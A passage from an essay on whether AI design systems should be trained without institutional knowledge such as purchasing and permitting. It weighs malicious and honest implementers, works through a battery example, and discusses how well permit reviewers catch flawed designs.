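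| Novices | None of these studies | Hong and colleagues: no clear benefit in the laboratory. Zhang: much greater accuracy on a computer. Nazoordeen: a fusor, with help from hobbyists |

The bacteriophage and protein projects had different goals, models and staff, so directly comparing the two columns of the top row can't show what either team would have lost or gained from a different kind of system.

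The novices all used systems with institutional knowledge, and most of them had no need for it. So nobody has tested excluding that knowledge from the AI when the implementers lack it too, which is where the exclusion should help most. The table also leaves out skilled people working alone, who count as neither novices nor capable implementers and are probably the most important group to study for safety.

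Such a study could use a harmless project that requires purchases and a permit, such as installing a small battery at a workshop. Researchers could train two versions of a model, one of them on data without institutional knowledge, and ask skilled people to complete the project with one or the other. If 60% finished with the ordinary model and 40% with the filtered one, about 100 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The result would also show how much the exclusion hinders legitimate users.

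### People who intend harm and people who don't notice it

So far we have treated all capable implementers alike, whether they want the harm or want a working battery and do not realise that it leaks. Institutional knowledge is useful to both malicious and honest implementers, but they don't have the same access to it.

Someone who intends harm can't rely on a purchasing department or a permitting consultant, because either might ask what the project is for. A malicious person therefore tends to have a lower h than an honest company with the same technical skill, and the exclusion takes away more of what they need. This is probably the best safety argument for the exclusion where dangerous objects are concerned. But as long as general models can give the same advice, withholding it from one design system mostly adds a step.

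The staff of a hostile government or a large criminal organisation already know the purpose, so the exclusion achieves about as little there as it does with a company.

Honest implementers get the full cooperation of everyone they deal with. Suppose a company receives 1,000 battery designs, ten of which have a hidden flaw. If its staff complete 35% of all designs, they build about 347 sound batteries and three or four flawed ones. If better staff complete 90%, they build 891 sound batteries and nine flawed ones. The proportion of flawed batteries is still 1%, but their number has more than doubled. Better purchasing and faster permits help the flawed designs as much as the sound ones, because nobody involved can tell them apart.

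Technical expertise doesn't reliably lead people to consider misuse either. The staff of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals were experts in their own model, yet they looked into how it could be misused only after a conference invitation prompted them to.

Nazoordeen meant no harm, but he went ahead after hobbyists warned him that high voltage or X-rays could kill him. He told Core Memory that the danger made the project more attractive, and he switched the machine on with a journalist sitting nearby. More information about the hazards would not have stopped him, although an inspector might have.

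### Whether permits and reviews catch the flaw

Supporters of leaving permits to people can reply that the permit process exposes a design to scrutiny as well as moving it forward. A company that applies for fire approval has to show its battery to people who are paid to find problems. If the company is good at dealing with institutions, it may bring those people in earlier and give them better information.

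Some reviewers do this work full time. Gillum (2023), a biosafety officer, describes a profession responsible for reducing risks in universities, hospitals and companies. He attributes much of his own competence to tacit knowledge he picked up from one situation after another. An officer with such knowledge might notice a problem with a procedure even if it breaks no written rule.

In the 1,000-design example, extra reviews would have to catch about 61% of the flawed batteries just to bring the number back down from nine to three or four. That is quite possible for a hazard that reviewers know well, such as fire, but they might catch almost none of the slow toxic leaks. Reviewers' experience also comes from past designs, so it is least useful for the unfamiliar ones that a powerful design system is supposed to produce. Reviews are even less effective if the company can keep resubmitting a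 design until it passes.

Hobby projects may also get no review, and there are few reviewers. Gillum writes that he is one of only a few thousand biosafety professionals in the United States. If AI multiplies the number of designs and the number of reviewers stays the same, each design will get less attention.

More open-ended scrutiny can work better. The conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals how someone could misuse the technology, not whether its model met a standard, and the company found an answer within hours. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers later briefed the White House. A permit office could ask applicants for a battery a similar question, such as what else the cell might release over twenty years and how they know.

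The reply about scrutiny is therefore a fairly good argument for having people deal with institutions, particularly if they read the design closely enough to answer questions about it. It is a weaker argument for keeping knowledge of institutions from the design system. The fire department would scrutinize the battery company's design just as closely if the system had read every fire code, as long as the company's engineers still had to explain the design to the examiner themselves.
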